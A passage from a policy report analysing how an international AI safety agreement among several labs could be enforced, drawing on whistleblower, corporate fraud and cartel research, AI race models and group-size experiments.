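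The range is so wide partly because Grimes counted everyone who worked at an institution, rather than only those who knew its secret. The 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, and the Tuskegee figure is the modern staff of the whole US Public Health Service. Grimes did this deliberately, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. But the independent scholar Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that the number of people who know a particular secret can't be inferred from the size of the institution. If 300 people at the NSA knew enough to expose the surveillance, each was 100 times as likely to do so as Grimes estimated.

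Hagen also objects that all three secrets came out. The sample can't include secrets that were never exposed, so the estimated rates may be too high. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his other assumptions were cautious enough to outweigh it. The formula also wrongly treats a yearly probability as a rate, so even a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a year. This error makes almost no difference for secrets shared by a few hundred people. Commenters criticized both the mathematics and the inputs in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), and Grimes's *Correction* (2016) changed the equations for groups whose size varies over time.

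The same three cases are more useful if we ignore how many people knew each secret. Grimes assumes that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did. If the chance was exactly 50 percent, the yearly chance was 11 percent for the NSA and FBI secrets and 3 percent for Tuskegee. A yearly chance of about 10 percent is therefore plausible for a lab, but probably on the high side, because the sample leaves out secrets that never came out.

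Hagen's most important objection for AI labs is that leaks often fail to expose anything. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Congress took an interest, but little happened. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also came forward before Snowden, but the surveillance continued. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he had proof. A group that included a Public Health Service employee also sent an editorial about the Tuskegee study to two national newspapers, but nothing came of it.

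An engineer who leaves a lab and alleges a secret training run might be in Klein's position, because a regulator may not respond to a claim it can't check. The most useful leak for deterrence may be one that tells inspectors where to look. The leaker doesn't need documents, because the inspectors can collect the evidence themselves.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Corporate fraud is a closer comparison than state secrets, since it involves companies that compete, hire from one another and answer to auditors. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) uses about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the 152 cases not exposed by the company's own governance, employees exposed the largest share, 17 percent. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed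 14.5 percent, journalists and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10.5 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, 7 percent.

Competitors account for few of the cases. The first five groups above and financial analysts account for 82 percent, and the SEC, lawyers and shareholders for another 13. Everyone else, including rival companies, makes up the remaining 5 percent or so. Some rivals may have secretly tipped off a journalist or regulator, but these figures are still poor support for a theory that relies on rivals for detection.

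AI labs may be better than other companies at spotting their rivals' violations. Dyck and colleagues argue that people tend to find fraud when their normal work gives them relevant information. An ordinary manufacturer has little reason to study a competitor's accounts, whereas AI labs constantly study one another's models and employ people who can tell how such models are made. This helps them detect violations that show up in a released model, but is less help in detecting skipped tests or violations involving a model that stays inside the company.

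The study also shows that people who speak up often suffer for it. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent said they had been fired, quit under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors at fraudulent companies who did not expose the fraud. A lab's auditor has similar reasons not to report wrongdoing.

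Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. American law lets people who report fraud against the government claim 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. These rewards are most often available in health care, where employees exposed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which came without a reward, had any effect.

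Even with all these observers, most fraud stays hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much is caught, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. After Andersen's client Enron failed, new auditors, journalists and short sellers scrutinised Andersen's other former clients. If those clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed all their fraud, then the share normally caught is the rate of exposed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients.

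The estimated chance of catching a fraud at any point was about one-third, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. The true chance is lower if the scrutiny missed any frauds. For a fraud that runs for two years, one-third works out to about 18 percent a year. An AI lab may need to hide what it is doing for only a few months, which leaves less time for anyone to notice.

### Price-fixing cartels

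Companies that secretly agree to fix prices also face rivals, employees and regulators who might expose them. Economists often say that authorities have about a 15 percent chance of catching a cartel in a given year. That figure comes from Bryant and Eckard, who estimated 13 to 17 percent from 184 American convictions. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, found about 13 percent for the European Union, and a later study of developing countries found 24 percent.

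*What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) shows that studies of how long discovered cartels lasted cannot isolate the rate of detection, because a cartel can also end when its members fall out. If each year a cartel has a 10 percent chance of collapsing and a 6 percent chance of being caught, its chance of ending either way is 1 − 0.90 × 0.94, or about 15 percent. The data would look the same if cartels never collapsed and the authorities caught 15 percent a year. So 15 percent is an upper limit on the yearly detection rate, and the true rate could be much lower.

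Some cartels are discovered through leniency programmes, under which the first member to confess escapes punishment. According to Competition Policy International, the American programme can accept a confession even after an investigation has begun, provided that the Department of Justice doesn't already know of the applicant's part in the cartel. Every member has evidence against the rest, so each additional member is another potential informer. If each had a 3 percent chance of confessing in a given year, the chance of at least one confession that year would be 9 percent with three members and 31 percent with twelve.

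Leniency also reverses the incentive in the volunteer's dilemma, where an observer who expects someone else to report a violation can avoid the burden of reporting it. Only the first cartel member to confess gets full protection, so a member who expects someone else to confess has to hurry. More members make it more likely that someone else is about to confess, which gives each member a stronger reason to go first.

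Members of a healthy cartel have a strong reason to delay confessing, because a confession ends the cartel and the confessor's future profits from it. Once the cartel has collapsed, there are no profits left to protect, so Harrington and Wei expect leniency to reveal dying cartels more readily than thriving ones. This seriously limits leniency's value as a deterrent, because the confession may come after the cartel has made its money.

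Cartels with more potential informers don't necessarily break up sooner either. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's 2006 survey of cartel research, *What Determines Cartel Success?*, found no simple relationship between how concentrated an industry was and how well its firms colluded. Firms with only one or two rivals may be able to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, and so never appear in the cartel data. Large cartels often have a trade association to organise them, so those that survive may be unusually well run.

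AI labs are only partly comparable to cartels. All members of a cartel share its secret, whereas a lab that breaks a safety agreement usually hides the breach from the other labs in the agreement. Those rivals have nothing to confess, so leniency gives them no reason to report, and adding more of them doesn't add accomplices. Leniency could still work on people who took part, such as a cloud provider that hosted a hidden training run or a manager who falsified test records. It could also work if several labs agreed to skip the same tests. For innocent rivals, a reward for only the first to report would create a similar race.

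### Insiders at AI labs

AI researchers have been unusually willing to criticise their employers in public. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In his announcement, which had about 172 million views, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the risk of extinction, but said he thought Anthropic was trying its best.

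David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls.

Coxon's career illustrates a source of leaks that exists only when there is more than one lab. Somebody who has worked at two can recognise that one has dropped a precaution the other still takes. But the posts Mok reproduces criticise a race that both companies were running fairly openly. Reporting a concealed violation would mean disclosing confidential information, which carries more legal risk than stating an opinion. The resignations therefore show that some insiders will give up a job over safety and can reach a huge audience, but they are weaker evidence that a secret breach would come out.

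In July 2026, a larger group of more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that urged the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) lists signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, among others. These employees might object if their own employer secretly broke an agreement to slow down, and they work at most of the labs such an agreement would have to cover.

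Signing was fairly safe, however. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, are anonymous in a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. If that many people prefer anonymity when their employer has no objection, more would presumably want it when accusing their employer of cheating.

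The law now protects some lab employees who report safety concerns. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models to retaliate against employees who handle the risk of serious safety incidents and report their concerns. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the Act. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026.

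These laws don't fit a voluntary safety agreement very well. Breaking the White House Accord does not in itself violate the California Act. A lab that ignored its own published safety framework would violate the Act, and an employee could report that. But the Act protects only staff with particular safety duties, which might exclude an engineer on the hidden training run. Neither the Act nor the Directive offers a reward, whereas the SEC pays people who report financial violations 10 to 30 percent of the resulting sanctions. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three people shared $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch.

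Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective because they have strong precedent and can check many kinds of claim. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between inspectors and employees, in case a determined cheater blocks other ways to contact them. An employee who would never start an investigation may still answer a direct question truthfully, and if inspectors interview everybody, the lab can't tell who talked.

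### Inspectors, rivals and insiders together

An illustrative calculation can combine the falling chance of inspection with the rising number of observers. It keeps the two inspections a year from the earlier example, each with a 60 percent chance of uncovering a violation. Insiders have a 10 percent chance of exposing it, whatever the number of labs, and each rival has a 5 percent chance. If all of these are independent, the chance that at least one of them catches the cheater is

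**p = 1 − (1 − 0.6 × 2/N) × 0.90 × 0.95^(N−1)**

In the last column of the table, the rivals all watch the same signal instead of observing separately, and that signal has a 5 percent chance of revealing the violation.

| Labs (N) | Inspectors alone | Separate rivals alone | Total with separate rivals | Total with one shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 5% | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 51% | 49% |
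| 6 | 20% | 23% | 44% | 32% |
| 12 | 10% | 43% | 54% | 23% |

If rivals detect cheating independently, adding labs first lowers the chance of detection and then raises it. In this example, the chance is lowest with five or six labs, and even with twelve it is slightly lower than with two. About as many labs signed the Accord as there are at the low point, but that is a coincidence, since the low point moves to four labs if each rival has a 10 percent chance of catching the cheater and to eight if the chance is 2 percent.

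If rivals share one signal, the chance of detection keeps falling as the number of labs grows. The true figure is probably between the two columns. Halfway between them, the chance of detection is 38 percent with six labs and about the same with twelve, so the extra rivals roughly offset the thinner inspections.

In the earlier example, a lab gains 30 by cheating unnoticed, and getting caught leaves it 90 worse off than getting away with it. So it complies if the chance of detection is above 30/90, or one-third. With separate rivals, the chance is above one-third in every row of the table. With a shared signal, labs comply when there are two or three of them, but they have a slight incentive to cheat when there are six and a much stronger one when there are twelve. These results assume that the gain and the loss stay the same as the number of labs changes.

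Insiders could lead labs to comply, because the 10 percent chance of an insider leak doesn't fall as more labs join. With a shared signal, six labs would comply if that chance rose to just over 12 percent, and twelve would comply if it rose to just over 22 percent. Rewards for insiders might raise it that much. The health-care figures suggest that rewards make employees considerably more likely to come forward, although they measure employees' share of detected frauds, not the chance of detecting a fraud.

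## Do more labs raise the gain from cheating and weaken the penalty?

In the calculations so far, a cheating lab gains 30 and risks losing 90 however many rivals it has. But a lab with eleven rivals can take business from more companies than a lab with two, and it probably has less business of its own to lose. A standard economic model of price-fixing cartels shows how these differences affect deterrence.

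### How much detection a shared prize requires

Suppose N labs keep a safety agreement and split a prize worth 1 a year, so each earns 1/N. A lab that cheats takes the whole prize every year until someone detects it, which happens with probability p at the end of each year. After detection, cooperation ends permanently and no lab earns anything more.

A lab that always complies has a stream of payments worth (1/N)/(1 − δ) today, where δ is again the discount factor. A lab that cheats earns 1 this year. If nobody catches it, it starts next year in the same position, so the value of cheating, V, equals 1 + δ(1 − p)V. Solving for V gives 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

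**δ ≥ (N − 1)/(N − 1 + p)**

or, solved for the chance of detection, when

**p ≥ (N − 1)(1 − δ)/δ**

If δ = 0.9, p must be at least (N − 1)/9 to deter cheating. That is 22 percent for three labs and 56 percent for six. For twelve it is 122 percent, which is impossible, so each lab would cheat even if it were certain to be exposed at the end of the year.

The earlier calculation combining inspectors, rivals and insiders put the chance of detection at 51 percent for three labs, 44 percent for six and 54 percent for twelve, if rivals notice cheating independently. Three labs therefore comply, but six do not. Going from six labs to twelve raises the chance of detection by 10 percentage points and the required chance by 67 points, so deterrence weakens even though cheaters are easier to catch. By putting one share of the prize at risk, a cheater gains two extra shares each year if there are three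 labs and eleven if there are twelve.

Deterrence fails with twelve labs partly because the cheater always keeps a full year's prize. Faster detection can offset the greater temptation to cheat in a larger group. If detection is instead certain after a fixed delay, and the prize arrives evenly through the year, twelve labs comply when the delay is less than about 10 months, six when it is less than about 21 months, and three when it is less than about 46 months.

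A δ of 0.9 may also be too high. The penalty for cheating is the loss of future cooperation, which is worth little to a lab that expects somebody to win the race soon. If there is a one-in-three chance each year that the race ends for good, δ falls to 0.6. With three labs, the required chance of detection would then be 133 percent, so even certain detection would not deter cheating.

### If the winner does not take everything

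These results depend heavily on the assumption that a cheater takes the whole prize. If a cheater earns m times as much per year as it would by complying, the requirement becomes p ≥ (m − 1)(1 − δ)/δ. The standard model is the case where m = N.

If m stays the same as the group grows, the required chance of detection also stays the same. In the first example, cheating raised a lab's payoff from 100 to 130, so m is 1.3 and a 3 percent chance of detection is enough for any number of labs. If the labs earn 60 a year in the race that follows, instead of nothing, the required chance is 8 percent. The single-year version of that example required 43 percent because a caught lab lost only one year of cooperation, whereas here it loses every year that follows.

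Gan's model offers a middle case. Each year of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against any one rival by about 2.5, so a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent. If the same multiplier holds in larger groups, that lead raises the chance from 17 to 33 percent among six labs and from 8 to 18 percent among twelve. The factor by which cheating raises a lab's chance of winning therefore grows with the number of labs, but it can never exceed about 2.5.

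The table compares these cases with the chances of detection from the earlier calculation, at δ = 0.9. In every case, labs earn nothing once cooperation ends.

| Labs | Chance of detection, separate rivals | Chance of detection, one shared signal | Needed if the cheater takes everything | Needed if it takes half of each rival's share | Needed if it has a one-year lead in Gan's contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
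| 3 | 51% | 49% | 22% | 11% | 7% |
| 6 | 44% | 32% | 56% | 28% | 11% |
| 12 | 54% | 23% | impossible | 61% | 13% |

In Gan's contest, even twelve labs comply with a one-year lead if they all watch the same signal. The "takes everything" column fits the belief that the first lab to automate AI research will dominate everything afterwards, while the last column fits the expectation that customers will switch freely to whichever model is best that month. Gan chose the 2.5, rather than measuring it, so that three racing labs in the model would spend half their computing power on research.

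*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) points to standard models of competing firms in which larger groups need less patience to cooperate.

Deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the gain from cheating. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and a team found to be developing unsafely loses its benefit while the others keep theirs. If an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast, a lone cheater among three teams gets 43 percent of the market instead of 33 if it isn't caught. A team will comply if the chance of getting caught is at least 22 percent. That minimum rises to 28 percent for six teams and 31 percent for twelve, and never passes one-third.

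However, that calculation leaves out the cost of precautions. If precautions cost each team a twentieth of the whole market, the requirement becomes 34 percent for three teams, 49 percent for six and 72 percent for twelve. When more teams split the market, the same fixed cost takes up more of each team's share.

### Do more labs race harder?

The cartel model takes the prize as given and leaves out the danger of the technology itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model on which much of the later work on AI races is based. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The parameter e measures how much a team minds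 a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. When μ and e are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 83 percent with six. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains the same extra chance of winning however many teams there are, but it suffers from the lower safety only if it wins, which is less likely with more teams.

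Armstrong and colleagues also found that a race can become more dangerous when every team can see the others' capabilities. The probability of disaster then rises to 67 percent with two teams, 75 percent with three and 86 percent with six. The leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead, and the runner-up tends to be closer behind when there are more teams.

As an exception, adding teams can lower the probability of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

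The teams in this model have no agreement to break, so information cannot help them enforce one. But the result is a reason for inspectors to be careful about what they publish. Reporting that a lab has kept the rules reassures its rivals, but revealing that it is two months ahead may tempt them to cheat.

Gan calculates how much safety a month of delay must buy before a racing lab accepts it. The cumulative hazard of catastrophe has to fall by at least

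**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only 1/N of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second term grows because each additional rival is another lab to take the prize from, and this outweighs the fall in π as N rises.

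| Racing labs | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

Under a common rule for all the labs, the delay would be worth accepting for a cut of only 0.25 percent. The gap between that figure and the racing lab's measures how strongly each lab is tempted to break the rule, and the gap grows with every lab that joins.

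This relies on Gan's assumption that adding labs leaves the industry's total hazard unchanged at any given research share, so each of six labs is half as dangerous as each of three. If each lab stays as dangerous as before, it takes the same share of its own hazard into account however many rivals it has. The required cut then peaks at 8.3 percent with three labs, and Gan's formula gives 7.0 percent with six and 4.9 percent with twelve. Each lab in a big group would race less hard, but the total risk still rose with every lab Gan added, up to five.

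The second assumption seems closer to how AI development works, since one company's training run doesn't become safer when another company starts its own. If so, Gan's model provides weaker support than its headline result suggests for the idea that each extra lab increases the temptation to cheat.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, whereas each lab that joins Gan's race brings its own computing power. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety. When more firms share the same pool, more of it goes to speed and less to safety, so the industry moves faster and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives.

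They also find a critical market size above which the risk is so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value for a firm, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer below the critical size and more dangerous above it. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and speed.

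The critical size also implies a stronger deterrent for large groups, because if a race among many labs is bad for all of them, they have more to fear from returning to it. In the cartel model, labs earned nothing once cooperation ended. If they instead lost as much each year as the agreement had brought them, the required chance of detection would halve, to 28 percent for six labs and 61 percent for twelve. Six labs would then comply at the 44 percent chance of detection used in the earlier calculation, but twelve still would not.

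The models differ on how rivals respond when one lab holds back. UChicago Harris describes competitors slowing down after one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, if one of N labs slows slightly, its rivals follow only when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the rest of a lab's value. This threshold is 3 times with three labs and 24 times with six. Below it, the rivals want to speed up, so an honest lab in a large group may encourage the others to cheat.

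Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of adding players. In its model, a catastrophe happens if the most reckless player passes an unknown danger level. The race is most dangerous with two players, and each additional player makes it safer. If the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, and doubling a player's strength multiplies its odds against a rival by eight, the probability of catastrophe is 6.7 percent with two players, 6.1 percent with three and about 4 percent with six.

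Polborn argues that a player who dies in a catastrophe loses just as much no matter how many others die, while a little extra recklessness is less likely to beat five rivals than one. The result also depends on how each lab contributes to the danger. In Polborn's model, a lab that pushes past the others bears the full increase in risk, whereas in Gan's main case its contribution counts for only one Nth.

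Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a first-mover advantage can make firms release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. A lab that would rather wait gains little from secretly racing ahead. This argument seems more plausible for releasing a risky product than for training a model, since a lab can train in secret and still wait to release.

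### When racing is the penalty

None of these race models lets a lab discover a rival's cheating and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does, for two firms. Each firm can change its development speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, slower than full speed. When the more capable firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

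A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, by less, with its rival's. If both race, both earn more for as long as they survive. The threat of a race therefore deters cheating only because a race is dangerous, which leads to three cases:

- When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race, because neither has much to fear from the other's response.
- At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing (going slowly enough to stay close to what is safe) are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
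- When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

A lab whose leaders think catastrophe is unlikely would be hard to deter this way, however quickly its rivals caught it.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. A firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead before its rival finds out, and the lead grows with the delay. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed and the honest firm keeps pace with it. If the cheater races in secret for six months, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development. The rival can then race too, but since neither firm can exceed full speed, it catches up only if the cheater slows down. The penalty may therefore begin only after the cheater has what it wanted.

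This result supports giving inspectors access to unreleased models, because what matters is how soon a rival learns of the cheating, not how soon the public does. It does not show what happens with more than two firms. With two firms, the victim of the cheating is also the only one who can punish it, but if one of six labs cheats, the five honest labs have to decide which of them will respond.

### Who pays for the punishment

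Punishing a cheater takes money and effort and may provoke retaliation, so each honest lab would prefer that someone else do it. In the two-lab example from the start of this report, lab B earned 100 when both complied and only 50 when A cheated. If a lawsuit that would stop A costs 15 a year, B will pay for it. With six labs, one cheater might cost each of the five honest labs 10. No single lab will then pay 15 to recover 10, even though the total harm is still 50.

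The five could split the bill and pay 3 each, but each then has a reason to let the other four pay, much as each witness to a violation has a reason to leave the report to someone else. A lab considering cheating that foresees this will expect a weak response or none, which lowers the loss L it expects.

Resuming the race doesn't solve the problem. Sonntag and Zizzo (2014) explain in *Institutional authority and collusion* that when firms punish a cheater by producing more or charging less, they hurt every firm in the market. Firms in a crowded market therefore have less reason to fear punishment by the others. In the earlier six-lab example, each honest lab loses 10 to the cheater but would lose 30 a year if the labs punished it by resuming the race. Even if labs are willing to carry out the threat, Sugaya and Wolitzky's result still applies, so collective punishment requires far more patience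 as the group grows.

People in experiments punish more than this reasoning predicts. In *Punishing Free-Riders* (2007), the economist Jeffrey Carpenter let group members pay to penalise those who contributed too little to a common fund. Members of large groups punished about as much as members of small ones, and the large groups contributed no less. Contributions fell when members could not monitor everyone else. The willingness to punish in large groups is encouraging for large groups of labs, but someone angry at a free rider may spend their own money on punishment more readily than a board of directors would spend its shareholders' money.

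A regulator removes most of the free-rider problem, because punishing cheaters is its job and taxpayers cover the cost. It can fine one lab without harming the rest, and the fine need not shrink as more labs join. But it could still have too few staff if many labs cheat at once. The White House Accord gives no regulator this role, and labs that jointly cut off a competitor as punishment might break competition law. Gan notes that even the signatories' regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

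A supplier of AI chips could also punish a single lab by refusing to sell to it, and this might be easier when there are more labs. If chips are scarce, a supplier with eleven other customers can sell the cheater's share to them and lose almost nothing, while a supplier with only two others may have to leave those chips unsold. The threat is weaker against a lab that designs its own chips, as Google does, or that already has enough for the training run in question.

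But the supplier needs a reason to act. If it cuts off a lab, it may lose that customer for good, while every lab in the agreement shares the benefit. Nvidia signed the Accord, but the Accord doesn't oblige it to stop supplying a lab that breaks its promises. A government could supply the reason by making it illegal to sell to a lab that inspectors have found in violation. The labs could also pay deposits in advance and forfeit them if an independent body finds a breach, so that nobody has to volunteer to punish a violator.

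### What happens in experiments

Economists have tested the effect of group size by having people run imaginary firms in a Cournot market, where each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Together, the firms earn the most if they all limit output, but each can earn more by producing more while the others hold back. Labs that would all benefit from slowing down are in a similar position.

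Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, compared markets of two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Pairs held back output to some extent. Groups of three tended to produce the amount theory predicts when each firm acts in its own interest. Groups of four or five never held back, and typically produced at least that much. Some markets came close to perfect competition, in which no firm can influence the price.

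Later work mostly agrees. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran two of their own, with 368 participants. Cooperation without an explicit agreement fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again when it rose from three to four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites a 2018 experiment in which firms that could not communicate held back more output as their number fell from six to four and from four to two.

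AI labs can talk to one another, unlike most of the firms in these experiments. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared price-setting firms that could communicate with ones that could not. Talking raised profits in groups of every size, and most in medium-sized groups. The five or six main American labs may therefore have more to gain from regular meetings than the experiments without communication suggest.

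In a Cournot market, adding firms changes both the temptation to cheat and the difficulty of trusting everyone. Martínez-Martínez and Normann separated the two effects. They recruited 142 people to play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. The payoffs for everyone cooperating, everyone defecting, one person defecting alone and one person cooperating alone were the same in every group size, so the minimum discount factor for cooperation was too. Each participant played 21 games, which lasted a minute on average, and could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time.

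In the sessions where players had only these two choices, they cooperated 57 percent of the time in pairs and 13 percent in groups of nine, and the rate fell with each increase in group size. Pairs and groups of three cooperated more with practice. In groups of three, the cooperation rate was 45 percentage points higher in the last seven games than in the first seven. Groups of four or more did not learn to cooperate, and almost entirely stopped cooperating within the first minute of a game.

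Since neither the gain from cheating nor the penalty had changed, Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what others would do. Suppose that a player thinks each of the others is equally likely to start by cooperating or to defect throughout. The chance that all of them cooperate is 50 percent in a pair, 3 percent in a group of six and 0.4 percent in a group of nine. For a player with these beliefs, the discount factor at which cooperating becomes worthwhile is

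**δ\* = (g + l) / (g + l + (1/2)^(N−2))**

where g is the extra gain from defecting alone and l is the loss from cooperating alone, each measured against the benefit of full cooperation. In one of the games, g and l were both 1. The ordinary minimum was then 0.5 for every group, but δ\* was 0.67 for two players, 0.89 for four, 0.97 for six and 0.996 for nine. A lab with δ = 0.9 and the same doubts would cooperate in a group of four but not in a group of six.

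Such doubts weaken deterrence even if detection is perfect, because a lab that expects the agreement to collapse has little to lose by cheating. Players in this experiment could see how many others were cooperating but not who was defecting, so they could punish defectors only by refusing to cooperate with everyone. Identifying cheaters and penalizing them individually might have helped the larger groups.

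Cooperation fell sharply in other sessions that let players choose any level between full cooperation and full defection, even though players could have used the intermediate levels to build trust gradually. A safety agreement with yes-or-no requirements may therefore be easier to sustain than one that lets each lab decide how much effort is enough.

In some experiments, larger groups cooperate more. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite one with 1,110 participants in groups of 10, 40 and 100, where larger groups contributed more to a common fund. In another, groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when each contribution brought every member a small return, and less when the return was large. In experiments like these, a contribution does more total good in a larger group because more people benefit from it. Safety work that protects everyone has the same property, but a lab that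 does it still bears the whole cost.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play rival companies in a version of the AI race. In every round, each company chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave it a higher immediate payoff. The company in front at the end won a large prize, but the more often it had chosen unsafe development, the more likely it was to lose everything.

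Across 180 races with three to five agents (6,120 decisions), unsafe play did not steadily rise or fall with the number of agents, and the pattern differed between models. When agents had no assigned personality, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85 percent of the time in any position.

These results are weak evidence about labs. The game had no agreement to break and no inspectors, and a player's choices may reflect confusion as much as strategy. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

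*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played the two-player game. Raising the maximum risk of losing everything from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often they chose unsafe development. Their position in the race mattered more, and players who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. If labs behave similarly, adding competitors increases the number with a strong temptation to cheat, because more labs will be behind the leader.

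## When one lab is caught, do the others keep complying?

When someone catches one of six labs cheating, each of the other five has to decide whether to keep complying, and its choice depends on what the other four do. A lab might stay in the agreement alongside one cheater but not alongside three. The same breach could therefore end with one lab paying a fine or with all six racing.

### How one breach spreads

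A lab's tolerance threshold is the number of known defectors at which it stops complying. The threshold depends on what the lab stands to lose. Suppose there are six labs and inspectors catch lab A. For each of the other five, complying is worth 100 when nobody defects, and an open race is worth 60. Each known defector lowers the value of complying by a fixed amount, and a lab stops complying once that value falls below 60.

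| Lab | Loss from each known defector | Tolerance threshold | Value of complying at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 45 | 1 | 55 |
| C | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| D | 15 | 3 | 55 |
| E | 11 | 4 | 56 |
| F | 9 | 5 | 55 |

B leaves as soon as it hears about A. That makes two defectors, so C leaves, which makes three, so D leaves too. The cascade reaches E and then F, even though F would have put up with four defectors.

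Suppose each defector reduces the value of complying to B by 35 instead of 45. With one defector, complying is still worth 65 to B, so B stays and its threshold rises from 1 to 2. No lab now has a threshold of 1, so A remains the only defector. The average threshold has risen only from 3 to 3.2, but the number of labs that follow A has fallen from five to none.

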